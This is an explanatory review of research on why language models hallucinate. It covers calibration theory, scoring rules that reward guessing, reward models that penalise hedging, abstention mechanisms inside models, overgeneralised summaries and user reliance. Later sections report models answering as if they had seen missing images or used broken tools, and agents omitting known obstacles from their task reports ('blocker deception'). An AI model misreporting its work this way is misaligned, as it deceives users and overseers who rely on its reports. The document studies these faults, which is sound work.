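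The factor of two comes from the two ways the judge can fail. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the judge's test. If the judge wrongly accepts one, the model must write it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice that share. If the judge wrongly rejects valid texts, the model seldom writes those particular texts, but texts below the cut-off still make up about the same share of a calibrated model's output as of real writing. Valid texts below the cut-off can make up at most V/E of the model's output, so errors must make up the rest of that share.

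A model with no information about someone's birthday gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the judge's test, so the judge mislabels half of the test. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7%.

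### Facts that appear once

The same reasoning gives an estimate of how many such gaps a model will have. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once, but their share indicates how many others it never saw.

The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 sightings, and 50 are of species she has seen only once. The chance that her next sighting is of a new species is then about 50 in 1,000, or 5%. If she kept seeing the same few species, she would have few single sightings and little reason to expect a new species. Similarly, models rarely get national capitals wrong because every capital appears many times in the training data.

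The exact bound is somewhat lower than 20%. If u is the share of facts that appear once and N is the number of training examples, then with a probability of at least 99% the error rate is at least

u − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With u = 0.2, E = 364, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the bound is about 18%. It also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as it appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when that assumption fails.

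Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. False statements rose less because miscalibration also rose, and the theory subtracts miscalibration from the share of facts that appeared once.

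Deliberately making models miscalibrated, by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, cut false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The experiments also included larger models fine-tuned on invented biographies, but all were far from the scale of a commercial chatbot. The results therefore support the direction of the theory better than its exact numbers.

Rare facts don't explain every error. In an example from OpenAI's preprint of the theory, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the correct answer is 1. The model receives text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out before answering and counts them reliably. Models also invent references to books and articles, even though a real publication usually appears in many places.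 Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

A model that matches its training data says "I don't know" in response to a question as often as the writers of that data did, but what those writers knew is a poor guide to what the model has learned. Someone who writes an obituary knows the date of birth, so the text gives it. The model learns to put a date there even when it has not learned the right one. Adding "I don't know" to the training data would therefore not solve the problem.

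The proof applies only to a calibrated model, which here means one whose probabilities match how often texts occur, not one that states its confidence honestly. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate. Post-training could in principle make a model behave more like that program.

### Tests with no credit for abstaining

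Most tests give a model little reason to say "I don't know." If a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, a guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a rule, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one of them must have some chance of being right.

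"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten tests from four popular leaderboards, using the June 2025 versions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses another model to grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. The grader is told to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. A model that admits it doesn't know could therefore score lower than one that gives a partly invented answer.

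Ten tests is a small sample, and it did not include AA-Omniscience, which does penalise wrong answers. But Ravikumar's *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found the same rule in four other widely used tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The rule affected how two OpenAI models from 2025 ranked. Kalai and colleagues tested both models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, without telling them how their answers would be scored.

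| Percentage of questions | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Wrong | 20.8 | 76.8 |
| Abstained | 63.2 | 2.6 |
| **Abstention rate when not correct** | 75% | 3% |

By accuracy, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini ranked lower only because it abstained. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%. By answering nearly everything, it gave about 6 more correct answers per 100 questions and about 56 more wrong ones, so the questions it had declined were mostly ones it would have got wrong.

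OpenAI argues that evaluations motivate developers to build models that guess, though it concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Ravikumar distinguishes this influence on which models developers release from the more direct effect of training models on a test's questions.

In a common form of such training, the model attempts a problem several times, and the training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose one of eight attempts is right, six are wrong and one is "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, the average is 1/8. In simplified terms, the right answer is 7/8 above the average, while "I don't know" and the wrong answers are each 1/8 below it, so training discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. If no attempt is right, all eight scores equal the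 average and the model learns nothing from them, so this scoring never teaches it to abstain.

A habit learned this way can spread to other tasks. Ravikumar describes a 2026 experiment by Yin and colleagues in which training on GSM8K, a set of math problems that involve no software tools, made models more likely to call tools that were not available. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained less after reasoning training, which is consistent with this kind of spread, though Ravikumar notes that their figure averages only two pairs of models.

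### Raters who mark down hedging

Computers cannot check the answers to many questions, so developers also train models on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of replies, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined several public collections of such ratings. Raters seem to have disliked doubt more than they liked certainty. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged replies 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Hedges such as "I think" were more common in the replies they rejected (5.02%) than in those they chose (4.47%). Emphatic expressions such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected replies (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), so raters did not favour emphatic certainty either.

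These differences are small, and the hedges may not have caused them. People tend to hedge when they know less, so the hedged replies could have been worse in other ways. Tests of reward models avoid this problem by changing only the wording. In the same paper, one reward model scored just the openings of replies to questions about capital cities, such as "I think it's", with no city named. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

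Newer reward models also have this bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every model tested scored direct wrong answers higher than wrong answers that expressed uncertainty. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. An assistant trained on such scores would be rewarded more for sounding sure, even when it is wrong.

Training on human preferences seems to teach models to sound confident. *Relying on the Unreliable* compared versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 from before and after this training. The earlier versions hedged more often than they used emphatic language, and the later version did the reverse. Simply leaving out hedges may mislead people as much as adding emphasis, because participants in the same study relied on plain statements about as often as on emphatic ones, nearly 90% of the time.

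### Confidence before and after post-training

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pretrained models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. It measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the words of its answer, a figure users normally don't see. Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. In Mistral 7B, for example, they rose from 97 to 1,366.

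Correct answers with such high confidence also became more common, so the multiples exaggerate the change. The share of highly confident answers that were wrong is a better guide. From the paper's counts, this share was 3% to 4% for the pretrained models and 11% to 26% for the post-trained ones, so high confidence became a much weaker sign that an answer was right. Some of the increase is because the post-trained models were also less accurate on these questions.

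When Huang and colleagues removed the chat format from three post-trained models and gave them the same bare text as the pretrained versions, much of the rise in confident errors disappeared. Mistral 7B made 63 confident errors before post-training, 1,630 after it with the chat format, and 864 after it without the format, so about half of the rise remained. Only about 15% of the rise remained in the Llama model and 34% in the Qwen model. These counts don't support the researchers' claim that most of the rise comes from changes in the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, rather than from the chat format. But post-training also teaches a model how to respond to the chat format, so it may be responsible for the whole rise, including the part that depends on the format.

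The same problem appears when models are asked to state their confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that post-trained models were significantly worse calibrated than pretrained ones, with or without the chat format. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models also give an answer higher confidence when it appears as their own reply than when it comes from a user. A model that answers and then rates its confidence in that answer is therefore likely to rate it too highly.

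Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training causes overconfidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that GPT-3 began to favour emphatic language only after training on preferences, whereas *BaseCal* (2026) cites evidence that imitating example conversations also causes overconfidence. But some kinds of imitation can reduce it. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared ways of further training a small Qwen model that had an expected calibration error of 0.163. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, left the error at 0.135. Training the model to imitate selected examples, including judgements of whether its own answers were right, lowered the error to 0.034. Whether post-training makes a model overconfident therefore depends on the training methods and data.

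### Signals inside the model

A model might give a wrong answer because it has no internal signal that it lacks the knowledge, or because it has such a signal but the signal has too little effect on the answer. Researchers can partly distinguish these two cases by looking for features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that go with a particular concept. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found features that indicate whether a model recognises an athlete or a film, and showed that changing them could make the model refuse to answer.

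Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises a study of how such features work together in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user addresses the assistant, but familiar names switch these features off. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognises the name and answers "basketball". When asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise, it apologises and declines to answer.

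To check this, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features when the model was asked about Batkin. The model then named a sport seemingly at random, in some cases chess.

This arrangement can go wrong when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known AI researcher, but when asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known one, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and when the researchers suppressed those features, the model declined the Karpathy question too.

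People make a similar mistake when they overclaim knowledge of a subject that feels familiar. This mechanism would also help explain why a model that knows more can abstain less often, since it recognises more names that it has only partial information about. This explanation is a conjecture based on a few examples in one older model. The researchers also had to make large changes to get clear effects, and some changes had no effect, so they had probably found only part of the mechanism.

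In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how ten smaller models handle questions that have no answer or lack the information needed for one. They compared how strongly each model favoured the best opening word for an answer and the best opening word for an abstention. The difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time. It also tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions to decline. Even so, the difference favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

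A model processes text through a series of layers. Nguyen and colleagues found that the parts that push towards answering are concentrated in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining tend to act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision to answer. Together, they make up a median of about 5% of a model's components.

Strengthening the late parts made the models decline more questions of both kinds. Moderate increases lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from about 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32% to about 42%. The models made both kinds of error even before the change, so they were often poor at telling the two kinds of question apart, rather than simply biased towards answering. A small program that read the same components directly made the right decision 12 percentage points more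 often than the models did, which suggests that the models contained useful information that they did not use.

This pattern differs from the one in Claude, where declining is the default. The two need not conflict, because Nguyen and colleagues studied other models and mostly used questions that nobody could answer from the information given. They did not examine wrong answers to answerable questions, which the hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience count.

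For some of those errors, the model may have no uncertainty to detect. Huang and colleagues measured the layer at which Mistral 7B settled on its answer, and found that confident wrong answers developed in much the same way as confident right ones. Some similarity was likely because they had selected only answers that ended with very high confidence, and other measurements might reveal a difference. But when they asked post-trained models the same question ten times, 68% of the confident errors were the same false answer each time. These errors resemble the students' belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and getting models to decline more often when uncertain would not prevent them.

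### Experts under the same pressures

Human experts have passed many exams, and most of those also reward guessing. OpenAI's preprint compares language models to students who bluff on a written exam, and argues that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty later, outside school. For example, someone who makes up a colleague's birthday is soon embarrassed. In this comparison, models are always taking exams and never get that later experience.

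The biologists who took LitQA2 seldom abstained, which fits this account because their pay rewarded guessing. The Weather Channel's avoidance of 50% forecasts is a human example of the preference for confident replies. A reward model that penalises "I think it's" similarly pushes an assistant towards sounding confident.

Human experts and models differ most clearly in what happens after a mistake. Weather forecasters soon learn of their errors and can adjust. When a chatbot gives a user a wrong date, the model changes only if the developer learns of the error and uses it in training. The user may not notice the error or may not report it.

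Doctors and political experts often lack such feedback too, and they are more overconfident than weather forecasters. We would expect this if consequences teach people to abstain, but it is only modest support for that explanation because the professions differ in many other ways. Still, it suggests that comparing answerers who find out about their errors with those who don't is more useful than comparing experts with models, since experts and models can each belong to either group.

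### Models that abstain anyway

Tests that reward guessing are not enough to make models guess, because leading models face the same tests and some guess much less than others. GPT-5-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini, although the same company released both in the same year and faced the same leaderboards. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 are also evaluated on the same tests, but their hallucination rates differ widely.

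This is consistent with the account if incentives discourage abstention without preventing it. GPT-5-mini's caution did lower its score, leaving its accuracy nearly five points below o4-mini's. A developer may accept a lower score because its customers want fewer errors. Ravikumar says that training for honesty has narrowed the gap in released models, even though the main tests still give no credit for abstaining. So the incentives help to explain why guessing persists, but a developer's choices largely determine how much a particular model guesses.

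New incentives don't change every developer's behaviour either. Google's hallucination rates fell sharply in the year after AA-Omniscience began publishing a score that penalises wrong answers, as the incentive account would predict, but Anthropic's rose. This shows at most that developers can respond to such a test.

Three of the four researchers who proposed the account work or have worked for OpenAI, which chooses its own training rewards and decides which models to release. Blaming public leaderboards is convenient for such a company. Their affiliation doesn't weaken the proofs, which anyone can check, but it is a reason to ask for independent evidence that leaderboards drive those decisions. Kalai and colleagues show that popular tests reward guessing, but they don't measure how much any developer's training changed as a result.

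Their own experiment also suggests that poor incentives are not the whole problem. They told GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 exactly how SimpleQA would be scored. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still answered too often, either because they misjudged how likely they were to be right or because they kept some of the habit of answering. The scores alone don't show which explanation is correct.

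## Are models' summaries more often plausible but wrong than experts' summaries?

Models from 2024 and early 2025 overgeneralised the findings of medical papers more often than expert summarisers did. But a system that searched the literature made fewer unsupported statements about genes than Wikipedia's volunteer authors did. Models have also described images they never received, which a human expert would be unlikely to do by accident.

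The tests in biology and medicine asked separate questions, so respondents could answer "I don't know" to any of them. Someone writing a summary can leave out a doubtful point without the reader knowing. Nobody can count these omissions, so a summary has no abstention rate. Researchers can still measure its precision, here meaning the share of its statements that the source supports.

In a summary, the equivalents of "I don't know" are "the source does not say" and "I could not read this". Both make the work look unfinished, and the person who requested the summary did not ask what the source leaves out or whether all of it could be read. Small risks of error also add up over a long summary. If each of 20 statements has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%.

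A summary can contain something invented, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist. It can also report a real finding but apply it to more people or circumstances than the source did. If the model never received the source, every specific claim in the summary is a guess, even if it turns out to be correct.

### Claims broader than the source

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The originals were 100 abstracts from general science journals such as *Nature*, 100 abstracts from medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and 100 full medical articles. Four of the models were in wide use in January 2024, and the researchers tested six newer ones in March 2025.

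They classed a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of three things: described a whole category without numbers or limits, as in "parental warmth is protective"; used the present tense, which turns a result about the people in a study into a claim about people in general; or recommended an action.

In one abstract, two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 summarised this as showing that the drug is effective and safe for these patients. The summary left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks and added a claim about safety that was not in the abstract's conclusion.

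*NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors, had published specialists' summaries of the 100 full articles. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the same articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves in this respect.

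An odds ratio of 4.85 means that the odds of overgeneralising were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts, not that the models overgeneralised almost five times as often. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of the experts' summaries had a generalised conclusion, their odds would be 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives the models odds of 3.2, which is a chance of 76%, less than twice the experts' 40%.

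The combined figure also covers models that behaved very differently. Based on the study's regression results, the odds ratio relative to the experts was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. This comparison included no Claude models, although they stayed closest to the originals when summarising abstracts.

The next table gives the percentage of texts with a generalised conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts. The last column shows the results when the prompt also included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

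| | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Original abstracts** | 20 | |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy usually made the summaries worse, raising the odds of a generalised conclusion across the models by a factor of 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to people thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they present this as a guess. They also tried only one wording, which told the models to avoid inaccuracies but didn't mention the scope of their claims. Asking the models to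 keep the original's tense and limits might work better.

Claude's good result is doubtful for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About 40% of its summaries contained generalised conclusions, practically the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 41% and twice the 20% in the original abstracts. Yet the researchers report that ChatGPT-4.5 differed significantly from the originals and that none of the three Claude models did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned 22 limited conclusions into generalised ones and did the reverse only twice. If both changes were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The evidence of faithfulness is stronger for Claude 2, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it was asked for accuracy.

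Newer models overgeneralised more often on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so more often than Claude 2, and LLaMA 3.3 more often than LLaMA 2. OpenAI's models were an exception, with ChatGPT-4.5 overgeneralising less often than the older GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences caused the overall increase, but they did not test this.

Some generalised conclusions do more harm than others. Under every prompt, the number of the four older models' summaries that newly counted as generalised equalled the number that changed from the past tense to the present, so the change of tense seems to explain nearly every case. For example, DeepSeek wrote that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers, where the abstract had "was associated". Many readers would take the two sentences to mean the same thing.

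The researchers judged the summaries against the original texts and did not check whether the broader claims were true. Scientists often generalise too. The researchers found that 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals already contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 20 of the medical ones. The study is therefore good evidence that several popular models were less careful than medical experts about the limits of a finding, but it did not measure how often a reader would have formed a false belief.

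### Statements without support

Skarlinski and colleagues measured something closer to error, and the model did better than people. They used PaperQA2, the search system that abstained more readily than biologists on LitQA2, to write encyclopedia articles about 240 human genes that already had Wikipedia articles longer than a stub. The researchers drew 375 statements from the two sets of articles and mixed them together. Experts checked each statement against its citations without knowing whether it came from PaperQA2 or Wikipedia. The percentages below leave out 35 statements that did not count as valid.

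| Percentage of statements | PaperQA2 | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 83.0 | 61.5 |
| No citation | 3.5 | 13.6 |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5 | 24.9 |

The researchers found that some of the unsupported statements were probably true but cited the wrong source, or one that was too general, such as a whole database. Others contradicted their sources, went further than the sources did, or had no support in any of them. These more serious errors made up about 7% of PaperQA2's statements (12 of 171) and 15% of Wikipedia's (26 of 169). The difference in misplaced references was not significant.

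PaperQA2's articles were also about a third longer, averaging 1,219 words compared with Wikipedia's 890, which left more room for mistakes. Even so, a typical PaperQA2 article contained fewer serious errors than the Wikipedia article on the same gene, unless it made far more statements per word.

This comparison is weak evidence about experts, because anyone can edit Wikipedia. Some of the people who write its genetics articles are surely geneticists, but others are students or enthusiasts, and many articles have grown piece by piece over years. A review article by a specialist in the gene would be a harder standard. Wikipedia's editors may also put one reference at the end of a paragraph to support several sentences, which would count against them when a grader checks each statement separately.

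The favourable result also depends on search. Skarlinski and colleagues expect that a model such as GPT-4 would still hallucinate at a high rate if it wrote the same articles without search.

The findings on the gene articles and the medical summaries are compatible because the graders looked for different faults. The gene-article graders would probably accept a statement that a drug "improves" blood sugar as cited and supported if it referred to a trial in which the drug did so, but the same statement would count as a generalisation under Peters and Chin-Yee's rules. A model that rarely invents anything can therefore still regularly claim slightly too much.

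### When experts prefer the model's version

Some experts prefer a model's synthesis to another expert's. *OpenScholar* (2024) describes a system that, like PaperQA2, retrieves scientific papers before it writes. Experts compared its answers with 108 that other experts had written to literature-review questions. They preferred the version that used GPT-4o in 70% of comparisons. They preferred a version with a much smaller model, of 8 billion parameters, in 51%, which is about even unless many of the other comparisons were ties.

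The system's strengths were mainly coverage and organisation, which make an answer useful but are poor evidence that it is correct. An answer that covers more makes more claims, and a judge comparing two long answers may not check every one. The preference for coverage also disadvantages silent abstention, because an expert who writes only about the studies she knows well will produce a shorter answer and may lose to a system that includes everything it finds.

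References are a good test of whether a model makes things up because each has to match one real publication. *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, a *Nature* news report reposted by Human Progress, reports, quoting a researcher named Asai, that GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong without internet access. That was half as many as GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's error rate must have been about 78%.

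The same report gives a far lower error rate for ordinary claims about people and places, with GPT-5 getting 1.4% wrong without the web and 0.8% with it. So a model's summary written without search could have almost entirely accurate prose and still list several papers that do not exist. A reader who judged the references by the quality of the prose would trust them far too much.

### Summaries of material the model never had

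OpenAI tests whether its models point out missing material, as a person usually would if an email arrived without its attachment. It removes all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and measures how often a model answers as though it had seen them. In a related test, the model needs a web browser to answer, but the browser returns only errors. OpenAI classes such answers as deception, though a model could also produce them without detecting that anything was missing.

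The table combines results for the reasoning versions of four models. The first two rows come from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, and the others from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Share of deceptive answers | Image missing | Browser broken |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% or 89% | 9% |

GPT-5 improved on o3 after OpenAI trained it to avoid this fault. OpenAI removed important content from users' requests, disabled tools, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The gain on broken browsers lasted through the next two releases, but the gain on missing images did not. The test may have differed slightly between the two reports, so the rise from 9% to 34% is less certain than the rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

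GPT-5.2 has two figures because OpenAI ran the image test with both strict and lenient answer-format rules. Some prompts ended with an instruction such as "Only output an integer", which leaves no room to mention a missing chart. OpenAI says the model prioritized this instruction over abstaining. That explains part of the result, since lenient rules lowered the rate from 89% to 54%. But GPT-5.1's rate was about 34% under either set of rules, so a strict format doesn't force a model to guess. Even with lenient rules, GPT-5.2's rate was about 20 points higher than GPT-5.1's.

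Other companies' models have the same fault. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that all the leading models it tested very often described images they had not been given, with no sign of uncertainty. Their written reasoning about these imaginary images looked the same as reasoning about real ones. Many of their answers were correct, because the wording of a question can reveal a good deal about the picture.

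According to The Decoder, the researchers also gave GPT-5.1 questions without their images, either with no indication that an image was missing or with an instruction to guess. The model scored higher in the first case, when it behaved as though it had the image. A high score on a test of medical images is therefore weak evidence that a model examined them, and a doctor reading a model's description of a scan cannot tell from the text whether the model received the scan.

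The fault is much rarer in ordinary use than in these tests, which were designed to provoke it. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of real conversations, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Deception here includes inventing facts or citations and making false statements about which tools the model had used. OpenAI made the estimate by having another model read the reasoning behind the replies. This method works when the reasoning contains a doubt that the reply omits. It may miss cases like those in *MIRAGE*, where the reasoning also describes the absent image.

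None of these tests included people. An expert without the scan would presumably say so, because she would almost certainly notice it was missing. This is the clearest difference between how experts and models summarise, though nobody has measured what experts do when the scan is missing.

The difference is smaller for a book that someone only mentions. If a user asks what an obscure biography says about its subject's schooldays, and the text isn't online, a model with web search could find facts about the person elsewhere and use them to write a plausible account of what the book says. To decline, it would have to detect that its information is about the subject and not the book. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed in a similar way when it recognised a researcher's name and attributed someone else's paper to him. People also bluff about books they haven't read, but they normally know they are bluffing.

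### Obstacles left out of reports

Models increasingly work as agents that carry out long tasks and then report what they did. This report is also a summary, and it is usually the user's only account of the work. If the agent could not open a file, an honest report includes "I could not read this".

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two tests, OpenAI's two latest models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem, which it calls "blocker deception". On most other alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

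The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary, which describes the omitted obstacles as "known". If that is right, the models detected the obstacles but did not report them. This is a different failure from describing a missing image because nothing in the model's processing marked it as missing. The failure to report should also be easier to correct, and OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

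An earlier model had the same problem. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI dropped its plan to release that model in October 2026 for several reasons, including that the model sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had and had not done.

Checking a report's statements one by one, as the experts did with the gene articles, would not reveal this kind of omission. Suppose an agent has to compare five years of a company's accounts and cannot open one of the files. It could describe the other four years correctly and conclude that revenue had grown steadily, and the reader would have no reason to suspect that a year was missing.

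## Can users tell when an answer is wrong, and does having one change their own judgement?

People who cannot answer a question themselves are also poor at telling whether a model has answered it correctly. Once they have the model's answer, they rarely say "I don't know". In one series of experiments with deliberately bad advice, access to an AI cut abstention rates from 17–44% to 1–6% when no money was at stake. Those users may not have been careless, because most had no way of knowing that the advice was bad.

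### Judging an answer by its explanation

A model has some internal information about which of its answers are doubtful. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of that information reaches users. They recorded the probability a model assigned to its answer, showed people the answer with the model's explanation, and asked them how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The 301 participants were Americans, and most had no training in the subjects.

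The table compares how well the models' internal probabilities and the users' ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's internal probability | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Users who read the explanation | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Users given one right answer and one wrong one would have rated the right one higher only about 60% of the time. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly did no better than the rest, which fits the earlier evidence that people can feel like experts without being experts.

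Users also overestimated the models' accuracy, at least on the multiple-choice questions. For GPT-3.5, their confidence was off by about 29 percentage points on average (an expected calibration error of 0.29). Some of this gap comes from the choice of questions. The researchers selected questions from the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, and users who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overestimated it. But the choice of questions cannot explain the low AUROC, because a general belief in chatbots raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

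The explanations may have helped so little because of how the models produced them. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the answer the model rated most likely, then asked the model to explain it. Text written to support a fixed answer tends to sound sure. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in ordinary replies, because after a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that agrees with it.

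In a second round, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest replies, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors (the AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Raters also tend to prefer longer explanations, so training on human preferences could teach models to make their answers look more reliable than they are.

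People were also much less confident in an answer when the explanation began with "I am not sure" rather than "I am sure". To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In these cases, users' calibration error was substantially lower and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their calibration was still generally worse than the models'.

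This result comes from a simulation. The wording participants saw was unrelated to how likely the answer was to be right, so anyone who noticed this had good reason to ignore the wording. No participant used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence, and people who used one for weeks might learn to take its hedges more seriously.

Knowing which answers were doubtful didn't help participants answer the questions themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Participants had to pick an option, so those who rightly distrusted the model's answer could only replace it with a guess. Outside the study, they could also decline to answer or ask someone who knows.

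### Medical answers and "I'm not sure, but"

A hedge can strongly affect whether people rely on an answer when they have little else to go on. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of the time when it began "I'm completely sure it's". The pattern was less orderly for intermediate phrases, with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's". That 16-point gap could be chance, since the percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. Steyvers and colleagues point out that this was a simulated trivia task without real model output.

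Hedges seem to have much less effect when a full, fluent answer follows them. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer from memory. All participants could search the web, and some also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers, four right and four wrong, were lightly edited replies that the researchers had obtained from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023.

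Participants who saw the AI's answers did worse overall, with 63.9% correct compared with 74.2% for those who didn't. When the AI was right, it raised their accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5%. When it was wrong, it lowered their accuracy from 64.7% to 33.0%. A wrong answer therefore did about three times as much damage as a right answer did good. If q is the share of questions that the AI gets right, access to it helps when

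10.6 × q > 31.7 × (1 − q), or q > 0.75.

An AI that was right less than about three-quarters of the time would have left these people worse off. This assumes they would have treated a better AI the same way, and that the eight questions are typical.

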